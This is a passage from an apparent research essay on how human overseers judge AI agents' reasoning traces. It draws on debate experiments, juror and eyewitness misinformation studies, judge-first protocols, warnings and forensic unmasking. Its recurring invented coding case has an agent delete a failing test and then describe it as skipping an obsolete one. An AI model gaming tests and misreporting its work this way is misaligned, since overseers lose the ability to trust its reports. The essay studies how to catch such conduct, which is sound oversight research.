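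The suggested questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. People who had them moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people who didn't, and less far towards its right ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that had read the answers. Two of the ten, at 87.5% and 89.6%, did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Reading the same answers may have pulled everyone towards the model's own 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back the best ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group was small and recruited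 separately, but neither experiment came closer to measuring the value of independent judgment.

### Who speaks last

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, compared debates in which the two models wrote simultaneously with debates in which they took turns. When they took turns, the judge favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing of models. The second debater can answer everything the first has written and then make a closing statement that the first cannot answer.

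The judge in that experiment was a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the questions were matters of opinion, such as moral dilemmas, so the result is not evidence about human judges or about whether order makes people choose wrong answers. People might even have the opposite bias. In the research on anchoring, a number influenced people more when they saw it before the evidence than after.

An order bias in either direction can decide a close case. If the last speaker gets a bonus of w in log odds, the net effect of a debate becomes a − b + w or a − b − w, depending on who speaks last. In the earlier example, a − b is 0.5, so if w is above 0.5, a judge with no prior opinion would side with whoever spoke last. Assigning the order at random keeps the bias from favouring wrong answers on average, but individual verdicts still depend on the order. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had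 the debaters write simultaneously, which removes the second debater's extra chance to reply, and showed their arguments in both orders.

In ordinary oversight, reviewers don't usually read arguments in a random order. They read the agent's reasoning first and a critic's objections later, if at all. A similar problem arises when judges can stop whenever they like, because the last argument they read goes unanswered. Michael and colleagues examined debates that the judge got wrong, and in 8% of them the judge had changed sides and immediately ended the session.

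### What jurors remember after a deliberation

None of these experiments tested whether judges could recall the evidence, and in most of them judges saw little evidence beyond what the debaters presented. Debate could help judges remember accurately, because an opponent can correct a false statement within minutes. But one side of every debate argues for a wrong answer, so the judge may also read more false statements than a reviewer who sees only a mostly accurate trace.

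The nearest parallel is jurors, who see the evidence, hear other people's accounts of it, and then have to decide. The best study of how those accounts affect jurors' memory is *Misinformation encountered during a simulated jury deliberation can distort jurors' memory* (Thorley, Beaton and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed 124 students half an hour of footage from a real murder retrial, in which the defence argued that the victim had shot herself. The students then read a transcript of six jurors discussing the case. Some students' transcripts included six false statements that favoured the prosecution, such as that a witness had called the defendant bad-tempered.

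After giving a verdict, the students said where they had come across each of 24 statements. Students who had read the false statements attributed 31% of them to the trial. Students whose transcript left them out still attributed 13% to the trial, presumably because the statements sounded plausible. Reading them therefore added about one false memory per person. Taking notes during the trial and having them available did not prevent this.

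Students who attributed more of the false statements to the trial were also more likely to find the defendant guilty. Distorted memory may have led to distorted verdicts, but the students gave their verdicts before taking the memory test. Those who had just voted to convict may have assumed that a damning statement came from the trial.

The study matches the overseer's situation better than most eyewitness research does. Participants were asked to judge, they knew the transcript was other people's opinion, and much of the evidence was spoken testimony rather than events they had witnessed. An important difference from debate is that nobody in the transcript challenged the false statements. Thorley and colleagues note that jurors rarely correct each other's mistakes, but a debater has every reason to correct an opponent's.

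*The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a two-sided exchange. In the first of its two studies, 275 people read a transcript of a sexual assault trial and discussed it online with two simulated jurors. For some participants, both jurors made the same false statement in favour of one side. For others, the jurors contradicted each other, one giving a false version that helped the prosecution and the other a false version that helped the defence.

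People attributed contradictory falsehoods to the trial less often than consistent ones that helped the prosecution. But they also rejected consistent falsehoods more often when these helped the defence than when they helped the prosecution, so something other than the contradiction may have protected them. In the second study, which had 339 people and no contradictory version, falsehoods that helped the defence were more likely to enter memory than those that helped the prosecution. The content of a false statement, and how well it fits what people already believe, may matter as much as whether someone disputes it.

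The contradictory version also differed from debate because each falsehood came from one juror instead of two, so people read it less often, and neither juror gave the correct detail. Every group read false statements, so the study can't show whether contradiction made them harmless. There is even less evidence on advocates' speeches. *Effects of closing arguments and adult age on false memory* compared an imaginative closing argument with a neutral one in a simulated trial. The imaginative one produced somewhat more false memories, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

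Even a prompt correction may not completely undo the effect of a false statement. Thorley and colleagues cite research in which misinformation kept influencing people's beliefs after a correction. For example, a reviewer might read one debater's claim that the agent skipped the test, then the other's reply that it deleted the test. The reviewer may well reach the right verdict that afternoon, but a week later they could remember both claims and be unsure which debater was quoting the log.

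## Judging before reading

Judging before reading is meant to protect overseers by having them reach a verdict before they see any model's argument, whereas debate gives them a second argument to weigh against the first. Researchers have tried versions of it with physicians, veterinary radiologists and online workers, but not with overseers who read a raw reasoning trace. Eyewitness research also gives a reason for caution, because people who recall an event before hearing a false account of it can become more likely to repeat that account.

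### The protocol

The overseer goes through four steps:

1. They study the evidence without seeing the model's answer or reasoning.
2. They record a verdict, their confidence in it and their reasons, and point to the evidence behind each reason. The software stores this entry with the time and doesn't allow later changes.
3. They read the model's answer and reasoning.
4. They give a final verdict. If it differs from the first one, they state the ground for the change in a form that someone else can check.

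The first step must change when the overseer is judging the answer itself. In the invented coding case, the reviewer has to read the agent's report to judge whether it is honest. But they can first write down what an honest agent would report from this log, for instance that it deleted a failing test and the remaining tests then passed. They then read the actual report and record a 30% chance that it is honest before opening the reasoning.

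If the reasoning changes an overseer's mind, a good reason for the change is one a colleague can check, such as "The developers removed this feature in March, and the test covers nothing else." "The agent says the test was obsolete" is a poor reason because it only repeats the agent's claim.

### Three possible benefits

A dated first verdict is useful even if it doesn't change the final one. It records what the overseer thought before reading the reasoning, which they may later misremember. It also lets an organisation measure how much the reasoning changes overseers' verdicts and, once the truth about a case is known, whether those changes were in the right direction. These benefits need little experimental support, but they depend on overseers taking the first verdict seriously, and someone who knows they can revise it may enter a quick guess.

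Testing whether judging before reading makes overseers' final verdicts less biased requires comparing overseers who judge first with overseers who read first, on both right and wrong answers.

The protocol might also give overseers a more accurate memory of the evidence, and only a memory test can show whether it does.

### Reasoning still persuades people who decide first

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, gave 752 online participants a task in which they sometimes knew more than the AI. Participants played hiring managers and predicted the outcome for 40 invented candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. A formula generated each outcome from the candidate's scores for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on fit. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI, Google's Gemini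 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

Participants first decided on each candidate on their own, then decided again after seeing the AI's recommendation. Every correct decision earned 7.5 cents, including the first ones, so participants had a reason to take their first decisions seriously. One group saw a message that the AI was thinking, then saw the recommendation without reasoning. Another group also read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third group read three paragraphs.

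| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI, same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that matched the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants who read the AI's reasoning sided with the AI more often, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact about the candidate. Three paragraphs of reasoning raised agreement no more than one paragraph did.

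The rise of about four points probably understates how persuasive the reasoning was, because the figures include candidates on whom the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If they had initially agreed on 70% of candidates, and participants only ever changed their judgments to match the AI's, they would have done so in 24% of disagreements without reasoning and in about 38% with it.

The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. After participants learned about personality fit, their accuracy rose less if they had been shown the AI's reasoning, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what participants knew. But the reasoning had also made participants slightly more accurate on the earlier candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, and a higher starting point reduces the gain even if accuracy ends up the same. The gain was 3.2 points smaller with three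 paragraphs of reasoning than with none, so if the reasoning raised accuracy by 1 point at the start, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points at the end.

Participants also read text that was more one-sided than a raw trace. To make the longer version, the researchers had a model condense Gemini's reasoning into three reasons for its decision, written as if Gemini were still thinking. This probably removed most of the original's doubts and false starts. The study's result therefore fits the exam experiment, in which one-sided explanations made people more lenient, and applies better to reasoning summaries than to raw traces.

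Because every participant decided first, the experiment shows that reasoning can shift verdicts despite the protocol, but not whether the protocol made the shift smaller. To find out, researchers would also need groups that skip the first decision, some shown the reasoning and some not. If reasoning raised agreement by 10 points among people who skipped the first decision and by 4 points among people who made it, the protocol would have removed more than half of the effect.

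The first decisions may also have been less independent than they look. By the tenth candidate, a participant had read nine explanations of how the AI weighed education against experience and could have started to think about candidates in the same way. An overseer who reviews one agent's work all day has a similar problem. Even if they reach a first verdict on each case before reading the agent's reasoning about it, the reasoning they read on earlier cases can influence that verdict.

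### Which order works better

Other experiments compare people who decide first with people who see the AI's advice first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports mixed results from earlier work with laypeople. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Green and Chen found only a marginal gain in accuracy from recording a prediction first, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato and others found no difference. Asking for a first decision is related to cognitive forcing, a wider set of methods that push people to think before they accept advice. Some of these methods, which make people wait for the advice or request it, have reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but people took longer to decide.

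Fogliato and colleagues then tested professionals, asking 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some radiologists saw the AI's predictions together with the image. The others recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the predictions and could revise their diagnosis. The answer key was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the researchers favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

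Radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a stricter criterion for accepting advice than a better ability to tell good advice from bad. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions from the start did only marginally better, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. Diagnosing first made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

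Diagnosing first did not take longer, which surprised the researchers. But radiologists who diagnosed first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. That would be a bad habit in oversight, where disagreement between the reviewer and the model is one of the best reasons to bring in someone else.

A more recent trial slightly favours reading first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 physicians diagnose written patient cases. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its own analysis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticised each diagnosis. The 27 physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. The other 43 scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis and revising their answers.

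The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% interval about −2 to 8), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that mattered most for treatment.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians usually scored higher when they moved towards its answers. A trial like this favours whichever order makes people follow the AI more. It provides much less evidence about cases where the model is wrong, which are the ones overseers are needed for. Among physicians who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, but the trial did not plant wrong answers to test which order better protected physicians from them.

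Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the physician. When physicians answered first, the AI received their answers with the case, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did. A physician who took this agreement as confirmation would have counted their own opinion twice. In oversight, the software should therefore hide the overseer's first verdict from any model that has yet to write them a summary or critique.

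### When recalling the evidence backfires

An overseer who writes down reasons may have to recall the evidence. Recall usually strengthens memory, so one might expect it to protect people against a false account they read later. In 2009, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, found the opposite. Their experiment had four phases:

1. Thirty-six students watched about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*.
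2. Half of them answered 24 questions about it, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant. They did not learn whether their answers were right. The other half played Tetris.
3. After about 25 minutes of other tasks, everyone listened to a recap that got eight of the 24 details wrong. For example, it replaced a hypodermic syringe with a rag soaked in chloroform.
4. Everyone answered the 24 questions from their memory of the programme.

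Students who had answered the questions earlier gave the false details about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. An experiment with 60 older adults found a similar increase. Psychologists call this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

One explanation is that recalling old material helps people learn whatever comes next. In *Retrieval practice enhances new learning* (Pastötter and Bäuml, 2014), people studied five lists of words. Those who took a recall test after each of the first four lists remembered about twice as many words from the fifth as those who did not. The tests seem to have renewed their attention. In the same way, students who recalled the programme may have learned more from the recap, including its mistakes.

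Students may also have learned from the questions which details to look out for. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) compared a first test with drawing people's attention to the key details by underlining them in sentences printed in red. People reported 34% of the false details after a first test, 33% after reading the marked text, and 23% after neither.

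Another explanation is that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while, so new information can alter it before it settles again. To test this, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich asked 48 more students to answer each question with everything they remembered from either the programme or the recap. Students who had taken the first test reported 21 percentage points more of the false details, but they remembered the true versions about as often as the other students did (54% compared with 52%). The true details had therefore mostly survived alongside the false ones, although the first test could have hidden some damage by also strengthening students' memory of the programme.

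### Retellings and separate questions

The form of the false account also matters. LaPaglia and Chan (2019), in *Telling a good story*, showed students a video of a bank robbery, tested half of them on it, and then gave everyone false details in one of several forms. The table shows how often people reported those details at the end. Each row comes from 60 people.

| How the false details arrived | Tested first | Not tested first |
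|---|---|---|
| In a full retelling of the robbery | 53% | 36% |
| In a retelling cut down to the key passages | 36% | 37% |
| In separate questions | 19% | 32% |
| In questions placed within a full retelling | 36% | 24% |

Earlier recall made people more suggestible when the false details came with the rest of the story, and less suggestible when the false details came in separate questions. In a third experiment, recall no longer made people more suggestible when the researchers shuffled the background passages so that the story didn't flow. LaPaglia and Chan think that a coherent story leads people to take in the gist and absorb the false detail with it, whereas a separate question leads them to think back to the exact detail they saw, which is easier to remember if they have recently recalled it.

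A reasoning trace resembles the full retelling because it goes through the agent's work in order and gives the context for each step. Earlier recall did harm when the account took that form. An overseer might do better with a list of the trace's separate claims, such as "the agent skipped a test", to check against the log one at a time. The experiment suggests that earlier recall could then help them spot mistakes, but this would be worth testing with real traces before anyone relied on it.

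### How delay changes the effect

All those experiments took place in a single session, and the effect can fade if more time passes. In *Immediate Interviewing Increases Children's Suggestibility in the Short-Term*, Otgaar, Chan and colleagues varied the delay before the false account. They showed 108 children aged 5 to 10 a film of a burglary and interviewed half of them about it, using an adapted version of a research-based protocol for questioning child witnesses. When the false account followed almost at once, the interviewed children chose an average of 2.41 of the five false details, compared with 1.52 for the rest. When it came a week later, the interviewed children were no more suggestible than the others and gave more correct answers about the falsified details, averaging 1.94 out of five compared with 1.23.

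Thomas and colleagues instead waited 48 hours between the false account and the final test. People who had taken a first test no longer reported more false details than others, and they remembered the original programme better, with 60% of their answers correct compared with 46%. But Chan and Langley (2011), in *Paradoxical Effects of Testing*, still found retrieval-enhanced suggestibility after a week, along with better memory for details that the false account had not contradicted. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the format, since their participants read the account at their own pace, as overseers usually do, while Chan and Langley's listened to a recording.

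The average effect is small. Butler (2020), in *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility*, combined 57 results from 4,898 participants and found that earlier recall increased acceptance of false details by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.30). The average was 0.30 in studies by Chan's research group and only 0.06 in studies by others. Butler had also tried to replicate the 2009 experiment with the same materials and failed. In this analysis, none of the delays in the procedure reliably changed the effect, so the results on timing remain tentative.

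*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a larger meta-analysis, found that testing people's memory of an event did not significantly change the misinformation effect. Together, these results suggest that retrieval-enhanced suggestibility is a real possibility for overseers, but not a strong reason to abandon the protocol.

### A reviewer who recalls the deletion

Suppose the reviewer in the coding case closes the log, writes from memory that the agent deleted a test, and then reads in the agent's reasoning that it skipped the test. They will probably read that sentence more carefully because they have just thought about the test. They might notice the contradiction, or they might just remember the word "skipped" better.

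In the robbery experiment, answering correctly on the first test only partly protected people from later reporting false details. After the full retelling, they reported the false version of 43% of the details they had got right earlier in the same session and 68% of those they had got wrong. Some of that difference may be only because the details they got right were easier to remember.

The reviewer can avoid much of this risk by writing their reasons with the log open. Participants in the experiments could not go back to the video, but a reviewer can copy the line that records the deletion and rely less on memory. Writing about the deletion will still draw the reviewer's attention to it, as the red print did for Thomas and colleagues' participants, so they might also learn the agent's version better. But if they later remember a skipped test, they can check their entry and see that the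 log recorded a deletion.

Waiting a week between reading the log and reading the reasoning would probably be a mistake. The delay might remove the extra risk that comes from recall (retrieval-enhanced suggestibility), but in the traffic-sign experiments, false statements did more harm when they came long after the event, so waiting could increase the overall risk.

### Clinging to the first verdict

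People may also keep a recorded verdict when they should change it. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their diagnoses when the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Fogliato and colleagues connect this to research on sunk costs, confirmation bias and the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. They also cite work by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret about the outcome, even though reversing had improved it.

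Other people have revised their verdicts readily. Fourteen of the physicians who answered first never discussed their cases with the AI, but all fourteen changed something after reading its analysis. Judges in the debate experiments by Carro, Rahman and their colleagues also recorded a verdict first, and they later corrected between 35% and 46% of their wrong verdicts.

The kind of advice may partly explain this difference. The radiologists saw only a prediction and a confidence score for each finding, while the physicians and the debate judges read arguments. A bare prediction gives people little reason to think they made a mistake. The radiologists also had 33 findings to reconsider in every image, so some may have kept their answers to save effort. If arguments get people to revise, then showing them a model's reasoning should make them less likely to cling to their first answers, even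 when the reasoning is bad.

Whether the protocol is worth this cost depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, and let C be the cost of accepting a wrong answer relative to rejecting a right one. Suppose that judging first lowers the acceptance of right answers by a and of wrong answers by b. The protocol then reduces the total cost of errors if

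(1 − p) × b × C > p × a

In a hypothetical case, overseers who read the model's reasoning first accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while overseers who judge first accept 80% and 40%. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, judging first helps only when the model is right less than two thirds of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, it helps as long as the model is right less than about 95% of the time. Judging first therefore suits a safety review better than routine work by a reliable model.

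The fourth step of the protocol could itself encourage overseers to cling to their first verdict, because they have to give a reason only if they change it. A fairer version would require every overseer to respond to the model's best argument. A reviewer who still thought the report dishonest would then have to explain why the agent's claim about the test did not persuade them, and might open the code to check it.

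### When the overseer has no view to record

Some overseers can't judge the evidence without help, and recording their guess before they read the trace doesn't make it useful. In the exam experiment, people who could not solve a problem seemed to judge its answer better with a trace. If they had recorded a verdict first and stuck to it, they would have lost any benefit from reading the trace.

An overseer who holds even moderately to a poor first estimate can end up less accurate than one who adopts the model's estimate. Suppose the overseer's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the overseer settles halfway between the two estimates, the resulting error variance is 25% larger than the model's.

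The protocol can allow for this by accepting "I can't tell" as a first verdict if the overseer writes down what would settle the matter. A reviewer who doesn't know the code might write that they need to know whether the tested feature still exists. They can then read the agent's reasoning for leads on a question they chose themselves.

Reviewers can also record a verdict on only part of the case. If a reviewer can see from the log that the agent deleted a failing test but doesn't know whether the test was obsolete, they should record the deletion before reading the model's reasoning and leave the other question open.

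Answering before seeing the AI's analysis may also take longer, though the difference in the experiments was modest. Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the analysis first, and the difference could be chance. But six of the 43 physicians in the group that answered first did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted the case into the AI without their own answers. Without those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, which was significantly longer.

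Those cases took about ten minutes each, but an agent's log may take hours to study properly. Reaching a careful verdict on every log before reading the agent's reasoning could use up most of the time that the reasoning was supposed to save. An organisation could instead require these verdicts only for a random sample of cases and for those where a mistake would be most serious. The random sample would still let it measure how far the reasoning changes its overseers' judgments.

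## Warnings, records and separate evaluators

Overseers who judge first still read the reasoning later, so they may need protection both while they read it and afterwards. A warning might make them read more carefully, and a written record lets them check what they remember. An organisation can also give the same case to a second evaluator who never sees the reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from eyewitness experiments and forensic laboratories, so it applies to overseers only by analogy.

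### Warning people before they meet a false account

In Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, people watched 22 minutes of a burglary film without dialogue and answered 24 questions, each about a different detail. They then listened to a summary of the film that described a third of those details correctly, a third incorrectly and the rest only vaguely. Before the summary, 21 people were told that the researchers did not know its source and could not verify it, and that they should answer only from the film. Another 22 people got no warning. The table shows how often each group then chose the right answer.

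| | Summary was right | Summary was vague | Summary was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 63% | 37% |
| Warning | 78% | 64% | 59% |

Without the warning, people did 26 points worse on falsified details than on vague ones, but with it they did only 5 points worse. The groups were small, so the warning's 22-point gain on falsified details could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 36 points. Everyone had recalled the film before hearing the summary, and recalling first can make people more suggestible, so the warning may suit overseers who judge before reading the model's reasoning.

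Brain scans suggest two reasons why the warning worked. When warned people heard a false detail, they had more activity in a frontal region associated with remembering where information came from. Throughout the summary, they had less activity in another frontal region, which Karanian and colleagues interpret as a sign of reduced attention. Reduced attention could make overseers miss useful parts of the reasoning. A warning may also slow them down, since people in a 1982 experiment by Greene, Flynn and Loftus read a false account more slowly after a warning.

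The instruction to answer only from the film is harder to apply to overseeing AI agents. It would suit a reviewer who has to report what is in a log, but a reviewer who must decide whether the agent had a good excuse has to consider the agent's explanation.

### Warning people afterwards

A warning can also come after the false account, just before the memory test. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers on such warnings. Accuracy on falsified details rose from 51.5% without a warning to 63.3% with one. Accuracy on other details fell from 74.7% to 71.4%, though that drop could be due to chance.

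They report that warnings cut the misinformation effect to 43% of its usual size. They got this figure by dividing the odds ratio with warnings (1.47) by the one without them (3.40), which understates the benefit because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. The gap between falsified and other details shrank from 23.2 to 8.1 percentage points, about a third of its original size.

If the drop on other details is real, a warning would improve memory overall only when more than about 22% of the details are false. The share is probably lower in many reasoning traces. A warning could still be worthwhile if the false details are the ones that decide the case.

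A newer experiment had weaker results. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, analysed data from 298 people who watched videos of four similar surveillance missions and then another person's partly false account of the first mission. Some then read a warning that people's reports can contain mistakes, along with an instruction to rely on their own memory of that mission. The warning did not increase correct answers on any of three memory tests.

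It did reduce acceptance of false details on the multiple-choice test, but only for details that had appeared in none of the missions, where acceptance fell from about 25% to 16%. It made no reliable difference when the false detail came from one of the other missions. This matters for a reviewer who reads many logs from the same agent. If the agent skipped a test yesterday, a false claim that it skipped one today may sound familiar to the reviewer.

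Smołka and Rubínová call their warning comparatively weak, but there was also only a small misinformation effect for it to reduce. Unwarned people who took the multiple-choice test were about 57% accurate on falsified details and 59% accurate on details the account mentioned only vaguely. Warned people were less overconfident, which is useful in itself, though this finding was exploratory. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) also reports less overconfidence, along with a smaller misinformation effect, among people who received similar instructions.

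### Would a general notice work?

Many AI products already warn that the model can make mistakes, in wording fairly similar to that of the warnings that worked. Karanian and colleagues didn't tell people which details were false, or even that any were. In the meta-analysis, warnings that only raised the possibility of errors were not significantly less effective than more specific ones, although there were too few studies to rule out a difference. According to Higham et al. (2017), warnings given after the misinformation eliminated its effect in some studies but left a robust effect in others.

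The most successful warnings explained that the researchers had planted the false details. No significant misinformation effect remained after these warnings, but they appeared in only three of the 25 papers, and an organisation can't give the same explanation for errors in a genuine trace.

Participants read one warning about one account, shortly before they needed it. An overseer would see a permanent notice on every case, find nothing wrong with most cases, and probably stop noticing it. A better notice would appear with the reasoning and specify what to check, for example: "The agent wrote this about its own work, and nobody has compared it with the log. Check every step where a test failed."

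These experiments measured memory, so they can't show whether a warning improves verdicts. A warning might only make overseers stricter with right and wrong answers alike. Knowing that a model is fallible is not enough, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew this and still became more confident in its wrong answers.

Warnings also seem to do little against choice blindness. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, witnesses warned about procedural errors were no more likely than unwarned witnesses to notice that someone had swapped their choice, but those who noticed did so sooner. An overseer needs a reliable record to catch that kind of error.

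### What records can and can't fix

Three kinds of record would help with different memory errors.

| Record | Error it can correct | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The log, open during the verdict | A forgotten or distorted detail | The overseer may see no reason to look |
| A line number for every factual claim | Mistaking the agent's statement for a log entry | Accurate claims can still leave out what matters |
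| The first verdict, stored unaltered | Misremembering one's own first opinion | The reasoning can still sway the final verdict |

Keeping the log open to overseers takes almost no effort, but some eyewitnesses gave false answers even when they could replay the film. Line numbers make checking more likely because they show the overseer where to look. In the invented coding case, the agent would have to cite a line for "skipped", and that line would show a deletion. No line in the log would support "obsolete", so the software could label that word as the agent's opinion.

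If a trace cites line numbers for 30 factual claims and each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all adds ten minutes. Software can confirm that a line exists, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim. Even genuine quotations can mislead if someone selects them to favour one side, as dishonest consultants could do in Michael and colleagues' debate experiment.

The first verdict needs protection from later changes because a false record can alter memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Cochran and colleagues altered records of witnesses' line-up choices. Of the witnesses who didn't notice, 54% later picked a different suspect, and 57% of those, or about 31% of all who didn't notice, moved in the direction of the alteration. A model that writes up the review should therefore be unable to edit the stored verdict.

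### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a similar problem to overseers, because the material they need for a comparison can also bias it. After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner had marked seven points on that print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, as Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) recount in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order partly because of this error.

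*Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA evidence, proposed such an order. Examiners document the evidence from the crime scene before they see the suspect's sample. They may later change their first analysis if they document the change. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) points out that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Its version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes. Examiners state how confident they are in their first analysis, and if they later want to change something they were sure of, the laboratory can forbid the change or ask another examiner for a blind review.

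An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, covers other kinds of information and has experts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for this. Under this version, an overseer would still judge the coding agent's work before reading its reasoning, and should also see any automated monitor's score late. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought two faces looked more alike when told that the software had found them similar, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

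### How well forensic safeguards work

Ulery and colleagues studied 170 fingerprint examiners whose software made them mark the crime-scene print before showing them the comparison print. The examiners made 1,696 identifications, all but one of them correct. They added or deleted features in 90.3% of the correct ones, so a change alone is almost no evidence of a mistake. Many of the added features were probably real ones that the comparison print helped examiners notice.

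The examiner who made the single false match had made unusually large changes, first marking 17 features, then deleting 16, moving the other and adding 13. Ten other examiners received the same pair, and none called it a match. The examiner who made the error had also kept none of the original features in 16 of 22 comparisons, so a laboratory that tracked large changes might have spotted the habit. An organisation could track overseers' verdicts the same way and investigate unusually large or frequent reversals.

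The study can't show that the fixed order prevents errors, because every examiner followed it. Research on signatures doesn't answer the question either. Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures* that nobody had tested sequential presentation for signatures, and described an eye-tracking experiment to test it.

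Tests of related safeguards have had mixed results. *Presentation methodologies* (Conlan, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) found that giving handwriting examiners a line-up of signatures instead of a single target made no significant difference to their accuracy. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, a line-up of fingerprints substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects, but neither method was better overall.

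There is much more evidence of the bias itself. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

### Giving the case to two evaluators

A fixed order still exposes the examiner to the biasing material eventually, so another option is to keep one person away from it altogether. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a Houston laboratory where a second firearms examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but managers hide them in some cases. The two examiners discuss any differences only after both have finished their work and a manager has documented their conclusions.

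In AI oversight, one evaluator would judge the evidence alone, and another would also see the model's reasoning. Suppose the first accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while the second accepts 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. These are the rates from the hypothetical experiment used earlier to explain sensitivity and criterion. If half the answers are right and the evaluators' errors are unrelated, their verdicts combine as follows.

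| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 63% | 13.5% | 38% |
| Only the evaluator with the reasoning accepts | 27% | 31.5% | 29% |
| Only the evaluator without it accepts | 7% | 16.5% | 12% |
| Both reject | 3% | 38.5% | 21% |

If the organisation accepts an answer only when both evaluators do, it lets through 13.5% of wrong answers instead of 45%, but someone has to settle a disagreement in 41% of cases. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because two people who study the same log tend to miss the same things.

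When only the evaluator who saw the reasoning accepts an answer, the answer is right 46% of the time, so the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right. The third person has to examine the reasons for each verdict, which a vote weighted by confidence would skip.

Over many cases, the direction of the disagreements is more informative. Two evaluators working without the reasoning would disagree about as often (42% of the time), but equally in both directions. Here the evaluator with the reasoning is more lenient in 29% of cases and stricter in 12%. The organisation would need to assign people to the two roles at random to measure this fairly, since some overseers are more lenient than others.

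### A combined procedure for the coding case

Suppose the log in the coding case takes 40 minutes to study. The times below are invented, but they illustrate where the extra time comes from.

| Person | Task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | Studies the log, notes what an honest report would mention, reads the report and files a verdict | 45 |
| Second evaluator | Reads the warning, log, report and reasoning, checks the cited lines and files a verdict | 60 |
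| Coordinator | Compares the two entries | 5 |
| Coordinator | Opens the code to settle what remains | 10 |

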